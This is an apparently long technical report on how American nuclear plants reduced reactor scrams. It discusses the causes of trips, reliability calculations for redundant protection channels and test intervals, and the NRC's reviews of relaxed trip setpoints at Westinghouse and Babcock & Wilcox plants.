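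When a plant can't make a part redundant, it usually monitors the part and replaces it before it wears out. Maintenance staff use failure records to estimate how long the part lasts and schedule its replacement during a shutdown. Component failures made up 47 percent of the causes that Stetson and colleagues recorded, so there was a lot to gain, but the failures were spread across many kinds of parts. Of 561 feedwater trips, regulating valves caused 38, pumps 31 and circuit cards 29, the most of any equipment. A utility that replaced only the worst few kinds of part would have prevented a small share of its trips.

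### Fewer mistakes in testing and maintenance

Human error accounted for another 31 percent of the causes. Operators made about 40 percent of these errors, maintenance workers another 40 percent and staff doing routine tests 14 percent. Replacing parts therefore also carries a risk, because more maintenance gives workers more chances to trip the plant.

One NRC report identified about 200 events in which workers went to the wrong reactor, train or component. Clear labels and a second person's check before anyone touches a switch help prevent these mistakes. For tests of protection channels, technicians can check that no other channel is already tripped, and supervisors can keep two risky jobs from overlapping.

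Japanese plants had about one-fifth of the American scram rate in 1985. Speakers at the Tokyo symposium discussed automatic testing devices, training and preventive maintenance. Some also discussed changes to scram setpoints, so the foreign record doesn't show how many scrams better work practices alone can prevent.

### The causes that remained

In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) found 383 scrams at American plants from January 2007 to July 2012, or about 70 a year. Feedwater trips alone averaged 112 a year from 1984 to 1988, although that count included some trips at reactors that were not critical.

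The researchers identified 96 scrams that a better design or process might have prevented. To qualify, a scram had to involve maintenance or testing of a control system, operators who struggled to control a system by hand, or a failed automatic system that had left enough equipment running for the plant to stay online. These criteria don't cover every kind of avoidable scram, so some of the other 287 may also have been avoidable.

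| Where the scram started | Scrams | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control system | 26 | Electronics (22) |
| Reactor protection system | 16 | Electronics (7), technician or operator error (5) |
| Turbines that drive feedwater pumps | 11 | Electronics (4) |
| Feedwater regulating valves | 10 | Air supply to the valve (8) |
| Condensate system | 7 | Several |
| Feedwater pumps | 7 | Several |
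| Everything else | 19 | Not broken down here |

Feedwater and condensate equipment accounted for 61 of the 96. More than 20 years after the owners' groups identified feedwater control as a major problem, single failures in the control electronics were still scramming reactors. Some plants had redundant controls by then. Quinn and colleagues thought that giving every feedwater valve a redundant electronic controller could prevent most or all such scrams. They also suggested replacing the valves' air-driven positioners with electric ones that have two power sources.

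Operators had tried or were already using manual control in 16 of the 26 feedwater control scrams. Manual control was therefore an unreliable backup, which strengthens the case for automatic runbacks. Some Combustion Engineering plants can make a fast partial cut in reactor power when the turbine suddenly loses its load. Quinn and colleagues thought other designs could benefit from this feature if they could also get rid of enough steam.

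Maintenance or testing was under way in 45 of the 96 scrams. Eight of the 16 protection-system scrams combined a failed component with a test that had put another channel in its tripped state. In five, one vote for a scram was already present and nobody knew. An alarm for that condition would let technicians repair the channel before starting a test, which would prevent spurious trips without weakening protection. Quinn and colleagues also suggested testing the protection system less often. Tests would then have fewer chances to cause a scram, but a channel that had lost its ability to trip could go unnoticed for longer.

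### Did the programs cause the drop?

Some of the improvement came from new plants maturing. According to an NRC study of new reactors, it is generally acknowledged that plants have more reportable events in their first two years. This fits the trip data, in which reactors licensed from 1983 on averaged 24 balance-of-plant trips per critical year in 1984 and 3.9 in 1988. Counting only the 76 older reactors removes most of this effect, although some of them may have been barely a year old when the study period began.

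The study also allows a rough estimate of how much aging helped those 76 reactors. Reactors one year older had about half a trip fewer over the whole five-year period, or 0.1 fewer per year. All the plants grew four years older between 1984 and 1988, so aging would be expected to lower the annual rate by about 0.4 trips. The rate actually fell by 1.2, from 2.8 to 1.6, so aging would account for about a third of the drop. This estimate is weak because trip rates varied widely among plants of the same age. Burns and colleagues had also found that the oldest plants were the smallest, so design may partly explain the difference between older and younger plants.

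Scrams were already falling before the programs could have had much effect. Plants averaged 6.5 trips in 1983, most of them automatic, according to Eisenhut's NRC memorandum *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*. The Babcock & Wilcox owners gave a figure of 4.3 for the industry in 1985. The two counts may not cover exactly the same trips, but INPO's 1985 conference paper also described considerable progress. But the balance-of-plant rate at the 76 older reactors barely changed between 1984 and 1985, then fell by 45 percent over the next three years. That pattern fits the programs better than gradual learning, though a single year-to-year change is weak evidence of the earlier trend.

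Peer review and regulatory pressure were growing at the same time. INPO expected to have evaluated most operating plants at least four times by the end of 1985, according to *INPO and the industry*. In February 1985 the NRC put off a rule on training because the industry had promised to improve it on its own, according to *NRC's experiment with plant personnel training*. The agency also began work on a maintenance rule in 1985, proposed it in November 1988 and deferred it in May 1989. Industry representatives had argued that voluntary improvements made the rule unnecessary, so utilities had a strong reason to show results while it was pending.

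Every utility had made the 1985 commitment, so there was no untreated comparison group. The Combustion Engineering plants are the closest substitute, because their owners' program mostly dealt with matters outside the balance of plant. Their balance-of-plant trip rate still fell by 49 percent, almost as much as the Westinghouse rate, which suggests that much of the improvement came from something the whole industry shared. This evidence is weakened, however, because the owners discussed these trips at their meetings and nearly all of the drop came in a single year among nine reactors.

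Relaxing the conditions that trigger a trip probably doesn't explain most of the decline. Relaxing the steam generator level trip should mainly reduce feedwater trips, but across all reactors in the study, turbine trips per reactor fell by about 41 percent between 1984 and 1988, compared with about 37 percent for feedwater trips. Among the 76 older reactors, component failures that contributed to trips fell from 138 to 82 a year, and human errors fell from 76 to 37. Better equipment can explain the drop in component failures more easily than the drop in human errors, which could reflect training, INPO's evaluations or the owners' work on testing and maintenance.

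Stetson and colleagues concluded that no single factor was the major reason for the decline. Deliberate changes at the plants probably produced a large part of it, since the effect of aging seems too weak and too many systems improved for relaxed trips to explain it. None of these studies can show how much the owners' groups, INPO and the NRC each contributed. Comparing plants that adopted the same fix at different times could give a better estimate. The Babcock & Wilcox owners had much of the necessary data, because their tracking system recorded what each utility had done about each recommendation.

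## Reliability calculations and test data

There have been too few real scrams to measure how often the control rods would fail to insert, so engineers calculate the probability. They estimate how often a single channel fails, work out how those failures combine under the voting rule, and compare the result with test records. The same method gives the rate of spurious trips.

### One channel

A channel can vote for a scram when nothing is wrong, or it can lose the ability to vote, which usually stays hidden until the next test. The calculations below use illustrative inputs:

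- *s* = 0.1 spurious votes per channel per year
- *d* = 0.02 hidden failures per channel per year
- *T* = 0.25 years between tests
- *R* = 8 hours, or 0.00091 years, to restore a channel after a spurious vote

If a single channel controls the scram, every spurious trip signal from it shuts down the reactor. The plant then has *s* spurious trips a year, or one every ten years if *s* = 0.1.

A hidden failure can begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. The chance that the channel has failed when it is needed equals *d* × *T* ÷ 2, which is 0.0025 with these inputs, or 2,500 failures per million demands.

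### Two, three and four channels

In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can scram the reactor, so the rate of spurious trips doubles to 2*s*. A needed scram fails only if both channels have failed. At time *t* after a test, each channel has failed with probability *dt*, and both have failed with probability (*dt*)². The average over the test interval is (*dT*)² ÷ 3, or 8.3 per million. This is a third higher than the square of the one-channel figure because the failure probabilities of the two channels rise together, peaking just before the next test.

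In two-out-of-two voting, both channels must vote for a scram before one occurs. Spurious votes occur 2*s* times a year across the two channels, and each lasts for a time *R*. The chance that the other channel also votes spuriously during that time is *sR*, so the rate of spurious trips is 2*s*²*R*, or one in about 55,000 years. However, a failure in either channel can now block a scram, so the chance that the system fails to scram when needed is *dT*, twice that of a single channel.

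In two-out-of-three voting, any of the three channels can cast the first spurious vote and either of the other two can cast the second, so the spurious scram rate is 6*s*²*R*. A scram fails if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, each with the failure probability calculated for one-out-of-two voting, so the total probability is (*dT*)².

With two-out-of-four voting, the same counting gives 4 × 3 = 12 ways for two spurious votes to coincide. A scram fails only if three channels have failed. The average probability that a given trio has failed is (*dT*)³ ÷ 4, and there are four possible trios, so the total is (*dT*)³.

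| Voting rule | Spurious trips per year | Average years between spurious trips | Chance of failing on demand | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *s* | 10 | *dT* ÷ 2 | 2,500 |
| One out of two | 2*s* | 5 | (*dT*)² ÷ 3 | 8.3 |
| Two out of two | 2*s*²*R* | 55,000 | *dT* | 5,000 |
| Two out of three | 6*s*²*R* | 18,000 | (*dT*)² | 25 |
| Two out of four | 12*s*²*R* | 9,100 | (*dT*)³ | 0.13 |

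*All channels fail independently, and technicians test them at the same time*

By these figures, two-out-of-four voting makes spurious trips about 900 times rarer than a single channel does, and failures to respond 20,000 times rarer.

The spurious-trip formulas in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* assume that an alarm reveals every disagreement between channels and that repair is finished long before the next failure. PTQ (2024), a refining-industry magazine, gives a formula for two-out-of-three voting that uses the test interval instead of the repair time. With the same inputs, it gives one spurious trip in about 140 years instead of 18,000. An alarm for channel disagreement is therefore much more useful than an extra channel.

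### When channels fail together

Suppose 2 percent of failures, both failures to trip and false trip votes, come from a cause that affects every channel at once, such as a calibration error. To account for this, Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, a set of slides for an engineering society, adds the one-channel failure chance multiplied by the shared fraction. Here that adds 0.02 × 2,500, or 50 failures per million demands. Shared false votes add 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 spurious trips a year, or one in 500 years.

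| Voting rule | Average years between spurious trips | Failures per million demands | Part of failures from the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10 | 2,500 | Not applicable |
| One out of two | 5 | 58 | 86% |
| Two out of two | 500 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Two out of three | 490 | 74 | 68% |
| Two out of four | 475 | 50 | More than 99% |

*Two percent of failures affect all channels at once*

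For two-out-of-four voting, the shared cause is 400 times as important as all the independent failures, so a fifth or sixth channel would change almost nothing. Shared causes can slightly reduce spurious trips under one-out-of-two voting, as the safety consultancy exida points out. If one cause trips both channels together, the plant has one scram where it might have had two.

Two-out-of-four voting is still much better than a single channel, but the improvement is now about 50-fold on both measures, which is one divided by the shared fraction. Adding more identical channels cannot improve on that. If the shared fraction were 20 percent, the improvement would be only fivefold. Voting reduces spurious trips only to the extent that channels fail independently, so if every failure were shared, four channels would perform no better than one.

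### One channel out of service

Whether technicians bypass a channel or place it in trip, the voting rule changes for the channels that remain.

| Normal rule | One channel bypassed | One channel in trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | No protection from this trip | Scram |
| One out of two | One channel | Scram |
| Two out of two | This trip can't work | One channel |
| Two out of three | Two out of two | One out of two |
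| Two out of four | Two out of three | One out of three |

In a four-channel system, bypassing one channel weakens protection only slightly, raising the probability of failing to scram when needed from 50 to 74 per million while the bypass lasts. If the channel is placed in trip instead, that probability stays at about 50 per million, but any one of the other three channels can then scram the reactor, at a combined rate of 0.3 times a year for as long as the test lasts.

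How much this matters depends on how long channels are out of service. In *Reliability Study*, the full Idaho analysis of Westinghouse protection systems from 1984 to 1995, Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) assumed two hours of testing and maintenance per channel per quarter for each of 16 trip signals. If every signal had four channels and technicians placed each one in trip during this work, the illustrative rates would give one extra scram in about 58 years. Monthly tests of the same length would give one in about 19 years. These figures count only random false votes in the other channels, so technicians' mistakes would cause additional scrams. Quinn and colleagues' scram review suggests that such coincidences were common in practice.

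Bypassing a channel has a much larger effect with three channels than with four, because the remaining two must both work. The chance of failure rises from 74 to 4,950 per million during the bypass. Bypassing each channel for two hours per quarter raises the yearly average by about 18 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for four channels. Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops generally have three channels, while Eide and colleagues modeled a four-loop plant, so their results may understate the effect of bypassing at the smaller plants.

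Operators face the same choice for longer when a channel fails. Under the rule Georgia Power described in a request to change its license, they could bypass a failed channel for up to six hours, then had to place it in trip if it was still not restored. Protection is weaker during the bypass, and a spurious trip is more likely once the channel is in trip.

### Finding failures without causing scrams

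Federal design rules require that plants be able to test protection systems while the reactor is running. NRC's *Issue 120* records that some older plants could not test theirs as completely as newer ones. Testing matters because the shared-cause term in the formulas is proportional to the interval between tests. It is 17 per million with monthly tests, 50 with quarterly tests and 100 with tests twice a year.

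Staggering the tests can reveal a shared failure sooner without adding more tests. If technicians test one of four channels every three weeks or so and check the others whenever they find a fault, a shared failure stays hidden for about a quarter as long as it would if they tested all four together every twelve weeks or so. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides spreadsheet formulas for staggered tests and for faults that an incomplete test leaves in place.

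Each test also has drawbacks. When the NRC asked plants to justify their test intervals after the Salem breaker failures, they had to consider the reduced redundancy, operator error and wear that can come with testing, as well as uncertainty about failure rates and common-cause failures.

The best test interval minimizes the sum of two risks. The risk from hidden failures is proportional to the interval and to the number of real demands, while the risk from scrams caused by tests is inversely proportional to the interval. The sum is lowest where the two risks are equal, so the best interval grows with the square root of the risk that each test adds and shrinks with the square root of the number of real demands. In the first section's illustration, real demands fell by a factor of eight, which would make the best interval about 2.8 times as long. If monthly testing was best before the improvement,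 roughly quarterly testing would be best after it. Choi and Jiang modeled the same trade-off for a shutdown system in a Canadian CANDU reactor, adding the core damage risk from spurious trips to the risk from unavailable channels.

### The Westinghouse case for fewer tests

In February 1983, the Westinghouse owners submitted an analysis called WCAP-10271 to the NRC. According to NRC's *Issue 112*, the owners revised it after the Salem failures and asked for four changes:

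- Test the protection channels every three months instead of every month.
- Let a failed channel stay untripped for six hours instead of one.
- Allow four hours instead of two to test another channel in the same group, with the failed channel in trip and the tested one in bypass.
- Do routine channel tests in bypass instead of in trip.

The agency accepted the analysis with limitations in February 1985. Its estimates show how closely the gains and losses balanced:

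| Effect of the changes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failures to scram | 0.4 more per million demands |
| Core melts after a failure to scram | 0.05 more per million reactor-years |
| Core melts after a spurious trip | 0.07 fewer per million reactor-years |
| Net change in core melts | 0.02 fewer per million reactor-years |

The net gain is the difference between two small, uncertain numbers, so a modest error in either could turn it into a loss. The agency's conclusion that risk hardly changed is safer. The benefit also looks small next to later figures. If each scram carries a 3 in a million chance of core damage, a saving of 0.07 per million reactor-years corresponds to one scram avoided in about 40 years of reactor operation. The analysis therefore used either a very small reduction in scrams or a much lower risk per scram.

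The financial case was much stronger. Testing these channels took an estimated 3,120 hours of work per reactor per year, and the longer interval would save about two-thirds of that. The agency estimated the savings at $160 million over the remaining life of 61 Westinghouse reactors. It closed the issue, concluding that the change would reduce the burden on plants with essentially no change in risk.

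Some Westinghouse plants couldn't use every part of the approval. According to Eide and colleagues, they could bypass a channel only by attaching jumper wires or disconnecting leads, so they still had to test channels in the tripped condition.

A further extension, approved in 1989, covered the instruments that start emergency cooling. In 2002, NRC staff recommended new test frequencies for the neutron detectors and new limits on how long a trip breaker could be bypassed, in line with a successor analysis, WCAP-15376.

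### The 1992 review of testing at power

In February 1988, the NRC's commissioners asked the staff whether plants should keep testing equipment while the reactor was running. Stello, the agency's executive director for operations, reported the early findings in *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power* (1988). The agency had already approved fewer protection-system tests at Westinghouse and General Electric plants and was reviewing six more proposals. Together, these would cut the number of tests on safety instruments to about a third.

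The staff then reviewed every test that operating licenses required and visited five sites. They looked for tests that could disrupt the plant's operation, wear out equipment, expose workers to radiation or take more time than their safety value justified. The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania did 14,888 tests in 1986, more than 40 a day, and its license conditions required about 98 percent of them.

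The tests that most often caused scrams were those of the protection system, trip breakers, neutron detectors, control rods, turbine valves and main steam valves. Stello put test-related scrams at less than one per plant per year, a small part of the total, so testing less could explain only a small part of the drop in scrams.

Stello also argued that maintenance could do more for safety than testing. Many of the failures that tests revealed came from dirt, loose parts or bent parts that workers should have dealt with earlier. A test limits how long a failed part goes unnoticed, while maintenance can stop it from failing.

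The draft recommendations included moving control rod tests at PWRs from monthly to quarterly and turbine valve tests from weekly to quarterly, if the turbine's maker agreed. Another would have deleted a requirement for BWRs to scram every 18 months to check the valves on the scram discharge volume, the piping involved in the Browns Ferry failure. Removing that test avoids a deliberate scram, and ordinary scrams operate the same valves. But ordinary scrams are a weaker substitute for the test as they become rarer.

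The NRC published the full review as NUREG-1366 in December 1992 and announced the results to every holder of a reactor operating license the following September in *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements* (1993).

### What the failure records showed

Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned scrams from 1984 to 1995, and the protection system worked every time. With no failures to count, Eide and colleagues in Idaho used a standard statistical method that amounts to assuming half a failure, and estimated 270 failures per million demands. Adding 3,262 tests of the protection trains lowered the estimate to 98. They thought both estimates were too high because there had been too few demands to demonstrate a lower rate.

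To get a better estimate, they broke the system into parts. They reviewed about 15,000 event records and found 800 to 900 failures that had, or might have, kept a part from doing its job. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would prevent a scram, to calculate how often the whole system would fail. They estimated 22 failures per million demands, with a 90 percent range of 5.8 to 57. The range used in developing the ATWS rule, 15 to 60 per million, was similar.

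| Parts that fail together | Share of the estimated failure chance |
|---|---|
| The two circuit boards that feed the breaker coils | 46.1% |
| Bistables | 11.5% |
| Voting logic cards | 9.7% |
| Signal processing modules | 7.8% |
| Trip breakers | 7.4% |
| Ten or more control rods | 5.5% |

These records also provide a check on the illustrative inputs. Adding up the failure chances of the sensor, processing module and bistable gives about 1 in 1,000 for a pressure channel. A temperature channel, which has more complex electronics, comes to about 7 in 1,000. The illustrative channel, at 2.5 in 1,000, falls between them.

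The 2 percent shared fraction is also realistic. A bistable fails to trip about 7.5 times in 10,000 demands. If the four pressure bistables failed independently, three or more would fail together about twice per billion demands. The study's estimate for a shared failure is 12 per million demands, which is about 7,000 times the rate for independent failures and 1.6 percent of the single-bistable rate.

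An accident that raises both pressure and temperature gives the system eight chances to detect it, but the second trip signal adds limited protection because the bistables are of similar types and can fail together. The estimated probability of a shared failure across both signals is 2.7 per million, about a fifth of the probability for pressure alone.

The study found a larger bypass effect than the illustration showed, because the simple formula assumes that every shared cause disables all the channels, while many disable only two or three. With one channel bypassed, two failed pressure bistables are enough to block the trip instead of three, so a shared failure that blocks it becomes about 3.5 times as likely. In the model, a channel was out only about 6 percent of the time, so the average probability of such a failure among the bistables rose by around 15 percent.

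### How firm is the estimate?

Almost half of the estimated chance of failure comes from shared failure of the two boards that feed the breaker coils, but Eide and colleagues counted no such failures. In 1989, maintenance workers short-circuited both boards at a plant that was shut down. Eide and colleagues left this event out because staff found the damage before restarting the reactor. Their figure for shared board failure therefore rests mainly on the pattern of shared failures among other components.

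Including the 1989 event raises the system estimate from 22 to 35 per million. Using only each component's own record of shared failures lowers it to 1.4 per million. Both readings of the data are defensible, but they differ by a factor of 25. Estimates in the plant owners' risk studies ranged more widely, from 1.2 to 180 per million. Eide and colleagues attributed this range more to different assumptions than to real differences between plants.

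Including operators changes the estimate more than most of these choices do. The manual scram switch bypasses the two boards, so the estimate falls to 5.5 per million when the calculation includes an operator who can press it. The analysts assumed that operators would fail to press it 1 time in 100 if alarms showed that a scram was due, and half the time if most of the trip signals had also failed.

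The trend in reliability is better established than its absolute level. Recorded failures of individual parts fell from a high of 81 in 1985 and 1987 to 38 in 1995. Shared and possible shared failures fell from 23 in 1986 to five in 1994. No component showed a rising failure trend, although the rate of unplanned scrams fell by about 90 percent over the same 12 years. This is good evidence that the Westinghouse plants did not reduce scrams by letting their shutdown equipment deteriorate. The failure counts do not show whether plants relaxed their setpoints, because a channel that trips correctly at a more lenient setpoint still counts as working.

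The largest improvement was in the trip breakers. After the Salem failures, plants added a second automatic way to open each one. In 1983, the NRC estimated the chance of both breakers failing together at 200 in a million without that change and 50 in a million with it. Eide and colleagues estimated 1.6 in a million. Their figure also depends heavily on records for other components, because the breaker records included only one possible shared failure.

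Evidence on the longer test interval is weaker. Eide and colleagues didn't know when each plant had switched to quarterly tests, so they assumed quarterly testing throughout and couldn't compare the years before and after. They argued that the change had done no significant harm because channels contributed only about a fifth of the failure chance, or a tenth if the model included a third trip signal. The formulas support this. Even if tripling the interval had tripled the channels' contribution, the increase would account for only about 3 of the total 22 failures per million.

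Newer electronics can shorten the time faults stay hidden without more manual testing. An upgrade called Eagle-21 checks itself continuously, and alarms reveal most faults at once. Some early units locked up because of a faulty timing chip, but control room alarms signaled every such failure and technicians repaired the units within hours. The whole system improved only slightly, from 22 to 20 failures per million, because Eagle-21 did not change the two boards that feed the breaker coils.

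Idaho analysts used the same approach for plants from the other three reactor suppliers. Their *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2001) covered Babcock & Wilcox plants from 1984 to 1998.

### Fewer scrams to learn from

As scrams become rarer, the shutdown system responds to fewer real demands, and tests can replace only some of them. In the Westinghouse study, tests of the protection trains outnumbered real scrams by almost two to one. But plants test the system in pieces, whereas a scram exercises the trains, breakers and rods together. Technicians check a channel by injecting a signal downstream of the sensor, and the test of the voting logic stops short of the breaker coils.

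In June 1991, maintenance during a shutdown damaged one of the boards that feed the breaker coils, and the checks before startup did not detect the damage. The reactor returned to power with one of its two trains unable to send an automatic trip signal. The other train worked during a later unplanned scram, and the review afterward found the failed board. If technicians had been testing the good train when the scram was needed, it would have been in bypass, and the automatic scram would have failed.

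## Trips that were moved, delayed or removed

Plants also cut scrams by changing the protection system. They raised setpoints, delayed trips and sought to delete some. Each change needed an analysis of the accidents the trip protects against. The fullest record comes from Babcock & Wilcox plants, where regulators made the protection more sensitive after Three Mile Island and later let the owners undo part of the change.

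### Why the pressures changed in 1979

Babcock & Wilcox designed its reactors to ride through many disturbances without a scram. When the turbine stopped or a feedwater pump failed, the control system reduced the reactor's power. Pressure rose during this runback, and at 2,255 psig a relief valve opened to relieve some of it. The reactor scrammed only if the pressure reached 2,355 psig. According to the B&W Owners Group (1985), the valve did much to keep the pressure below that level during runbacks.

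The drawback was that a relief valve can stick open, as one did at Three Mile Island. The NRC, citing Babcock & Wilcox, reported about 146 openings at the company's plants before that accident. The agency later used a 2 percent chance of sticking per opening, which would mean about three in 146.

Three weeks after the accident, the NRC told owners in *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) to study settings that would scram the reactor before the valve opened. Running plants had 24 hours to respond. The new settings were not allowed to make the separate safety valves open more often. Operators also had to scram by hand in disturbances that raised the pressure, such as a turbine stop, and owners had to propose automatic scrams for several of these. The NRC left the exact pressures to the owners' analysis.

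| Period | Relief valve opens | High-pressure scram | Scram when the turbine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1979 changes | 2,255 psig | 2,355 psig | None (the reactor ran back) |
| After the 1979 changes | 2,450 psig | 2,300 psig | At 20 percent power or more |
| After the 1986 approvals | 2,450 psig | 2,355 psig | At 45 percent power or more |

The 1979 settings reversed the order of the two actions and worked as intended. In the high-pressure scrams the owners later reviewed, pressure never reached the valve's new setpoint.

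These changes led to more scrams. Plants averaged about as many high-pressure scrams as before, 1.86 per reactor per year from 1980 to 1984, but they now also scrammed on turbine stops and on the loss of both feedwater pumps, before the pressure had time to rise. When the owners included these scrams, the total rate was about double that before 1979. Turbine stops alone caused 52 scrams in 35 reactor-years, or about 1.5 per reactor per year. The true increase may have been larger, since the earlier records include each plant's first years, when scrams are most common.

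A rough calculation suggests that the 1979 change was still worthwhile. Before it, the pressure passed the relief valve's setpoint on the way to every high-pressure scram, so the valve opened at least 1.86 times a year. The calculation assumes that 2 percent of those openings left the valve stuck open. NRC's *Issue 90*, a risk assessment from 1984, gives a 1 in 10 chance that operators fail to shut off the leak and about a 1 in 40 chance that the core then melts. Multiplying these gives roughly 100 core melts per million reactor-years. The extra scrams, each with a 3 in a million chance of a core melt, add about 6. Even if the leak estimate were ten times too high, the change would still prevent more core melts than it caused.

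### Raising the pressure trip again

In November 1985 the owners asked to return the high-pressure trip to 2,355 psig while leaving the relief valve set at 2,450 psig. This could restore only part of the old runback ability, because the valve would no longer help hold the pressure down.

The owners expected to avoid scrams mostly during slow disturbances. If the pressure rises by 1 or 2 psi per second, another 55 psi gives operators 30 seconds to a minute longer to switch away from a failed sensor or take over a control by hand. The owners reviewed 47 high-pressure scrams and judged that 12 could probably have been avoided this way. That is 0.34 scrams per reactor per year, out of a total of 5.3. The estimate depends on what operators would have done with the extra time, which the owners acknowledged they couldn't establish with certainty. It may be optimistic, since manual control often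 failed to prevent feedwater scrams in later years.

The NRC had two requirements for the relief valve. Fewer than 5 percent of high-pressure scrams could open it, and leaks from a stuck valve had to stay below 1 per 1,000 reactor-years. The difficulty is that pressure keeps rising for a short time after a scram begins. This overshoot was less than 60 psi in all 47 scrams. The analysts then simulated a large number of scrams by drawing random values:

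1. Each of the four channels gets an error in its setpoint of up to 5 psi on the high side, plus errors in its signal processing.
2. Two channels reach their setpoints, and the scram begins at the higher of the two pressures.
3. The simulation adds an overshoot of 10 to 60 psi, following the pattern of the 47 scrams.
4. The result goes to the valve's own instruments, whose setpoint can be up to 5 psi low.

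The valve opened once in 100,000 simulated scrams. Even if the reactor trips 5 psi too high and has the largest overshoot, pressure reaches only 2,420 psig, which is 25 psi below the lowest valve setpoint. The simulated valve can therefore open only when signal-processing errors make up the difference.

The 60 psi cap on overshoot is the weak point. No overshoot in 47 scrams exceeded it, but at the 95 percent confidence level that rules out only a rate above about 6 percent, so the cap also has to be justified by physics. The analysts used a computer model to simulate a turbine stop at full power with no anticipatory scram, which should give the largest overshoot. The model agreed with plant records at the 2,300 psig setpoint and predicted a slightly smaller overshoot at 2,355 psig. The analysts also counted some instrument errors twice, which makes the estimate more cautious. The valve could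 open 5,000 times as often as they calculated before it reached the 5 percent limit.

The estimated leak rate exceeded the required limit of 1 per 1,000 reactor-years, but the NRC staff accepted it because it lay within the range that a 1975 federal risk study gave for leaks of this size. The relief valve was expected to open about 0.08 times per reactor-year from all causes, mostly because operators opened it deliberately under their emergency guidelines. With a 2 percent chance of sticking open each time, that gives 1.6 leaks per 1,000 reactor-years. The new setpoint barely affected this rate, since it accounted for about one opening in 4,000.

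The NRC approved the change in April 1986. Pastis (1986), in *Acceptance of Babcock & Wilcox Topical Reports BAW-1890 and BAW-1893*, sent the staff's evaluation to Duke Power, which owned three of the plants. The relief valve had to stay set at 2,450 psig. Each utility still had to request a change to its own license, and the staff would check that the shared analysis applied to its plant. The staff also asked to be told of any significant deviation from the analysts' assumptions as plants gained experience with the new setpoint.

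### Scrams when the turbine stops

The owners also wanted to raise the power level above which a turbine stop scrams the reactor. In *Basis for Raising Arming Threshold for Anticipatory Reactor Trip on Turbine Trip*, Tally and Weimer (1986) simulated turbine stops at a plant much like Rancho Seco to find how high that level could be set.

When the turbine stops, some of the steam flows through bypass valves to the condenser. As steam pressure rises, the first group of safety valves on the steam lines opens and releases about 28 percent of full steam flow. The reactor avoids a scram if its power falls to the level these routes can carry before reactor pressure reaches the trip setpoint.

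| Starting power | Point in the fuel cycle | Condenser bypass | Peak pressure | Result with the trip at 2,355 psig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Beginning | 15% | 2,256 psig | No scram |
| 40% | Beginning | 15% | 2,335 psig | No scram (but a scram at 2,300) |
| 59% | Middle | 15% | 2,355 psig | Scram after 8 seconds |
| 59% | End | 15% | Almost 2,355 psig | No scram |
| 70% | End | 25% | Similar to the row above | No scram |

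The point in the fuel cycle matters because hotter water slows neutrons less effectively, which reduces power, and this effect grows stronger as the fuel ages. Commanding a faster runback made no difference because the rods were already moving in at full speed and the pressure peaked within about 15 seconds. Doubling the spray that cools the steam in the pressurizer lowered the pressure by only 11 psi.

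Tally and Weimer concluded that every plant should withstand a turbine stop from 45 percent power without a scram, and that Three Mile Island Unit 1 could do so from 75 percent because of its larger safety valve capacity. They assumed that 30 percent of runbacks would fail. A failed runback ends in a scram on high pressure, so the reactor is still protected but scrams later. At that failure rate, and with 12 turbine stops at 40 percent power or less in 35 reactor-years, the change would prevent 0.24 scrams per reactor per year.

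That reduction looks too high. The owners' list shows that six of the 12 scrams started below 20 percent power, where the turbine trip should not have been active, although the NRC staff described all 12 as starting between 20 and 40 percent. Unless some plants had activated the trip at lower power, raising the threshold could have prevented only the other six, which would halve the reduction to 0.12 a year.

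The runback also depends on steam line safety valves, which had behaved abnormally after some scrams. The B&W Owners Group separately recommended finding out why. By June 1988, five of the seven utilities on the group's list had finished both setpoint changes, and a sixth planned to finish that August. The seventh, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had a plant still under construction.

The owners' figures suggest that the two changes together would prevent about 0.6 scrams a year. The rate of balance-of-plant trips at Babcock & Wilcox reactors fell by 0.9 per critical year between 1986 and 1988, so less sensitive protection could explain much of that drop. The same can't be assumed of other plants, because the NRC had not tightened their protection in this way.

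### What an early trip is worth

The NRC's assessment in Issue 90 began with a different complaint about anticipatory trips, because inspectors had found that owners often did little or no maintenance on them. In the agency's strict sense, a trip is anticipatory only if the plant's safety analysis doesn't rely on it. Regulators had originally treated such trips as a convenience for the owners, so the licenses of some older plants had no requirements for them. The staff then calculated how the lack of maintenance affected Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants.

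They assumed that a neglected trip would fail 1 time in 100 and a maintained one 1 time in 10,000. The first number was a judgment, which they based partly on conversations with the senior inspector who had raised the issue. For the trip on a turbine stop, the main danger was again a stuck relief valve:

- Extra leaks per year = 2.12 turbine stops × 0.0099 added chance that the trip fails × 0.5 chance that the relief valve opens × 0.01 chance that it sticks × 0.1 chance that operators don't shut off the leak = about 0.00001

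About 1 in 40 such leaks would melt the core, so neglecting the trip added 0.26 core melts per million reactor-years. The staff calculated the same increase for neglecting a trip that responds to low water in a steam generator when steam is leaving much faster than feedwater is arriving. Neglecting trips that operate only during startup added almost nothing. The total increase, 0.52 core melts per million reactor-years, is about the same as the core-melt risk from one additional scram every six years.

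The staff estimated that formal requirements at about 20 plants would cost $2 million and reduce the public's total radiation dose by 170 man-rem. They gave the issue a low priority in August 1984. In 1995 the Commission set a value of $2,000 per man-rem. The requirements would cost $11,765 per man-rem avoided, which put the issue in the category to be dropped. The estimate did not count what owners would save by avoiding cleanup after a relief valve opened. The staff thought these savings could raise the priority significantly.

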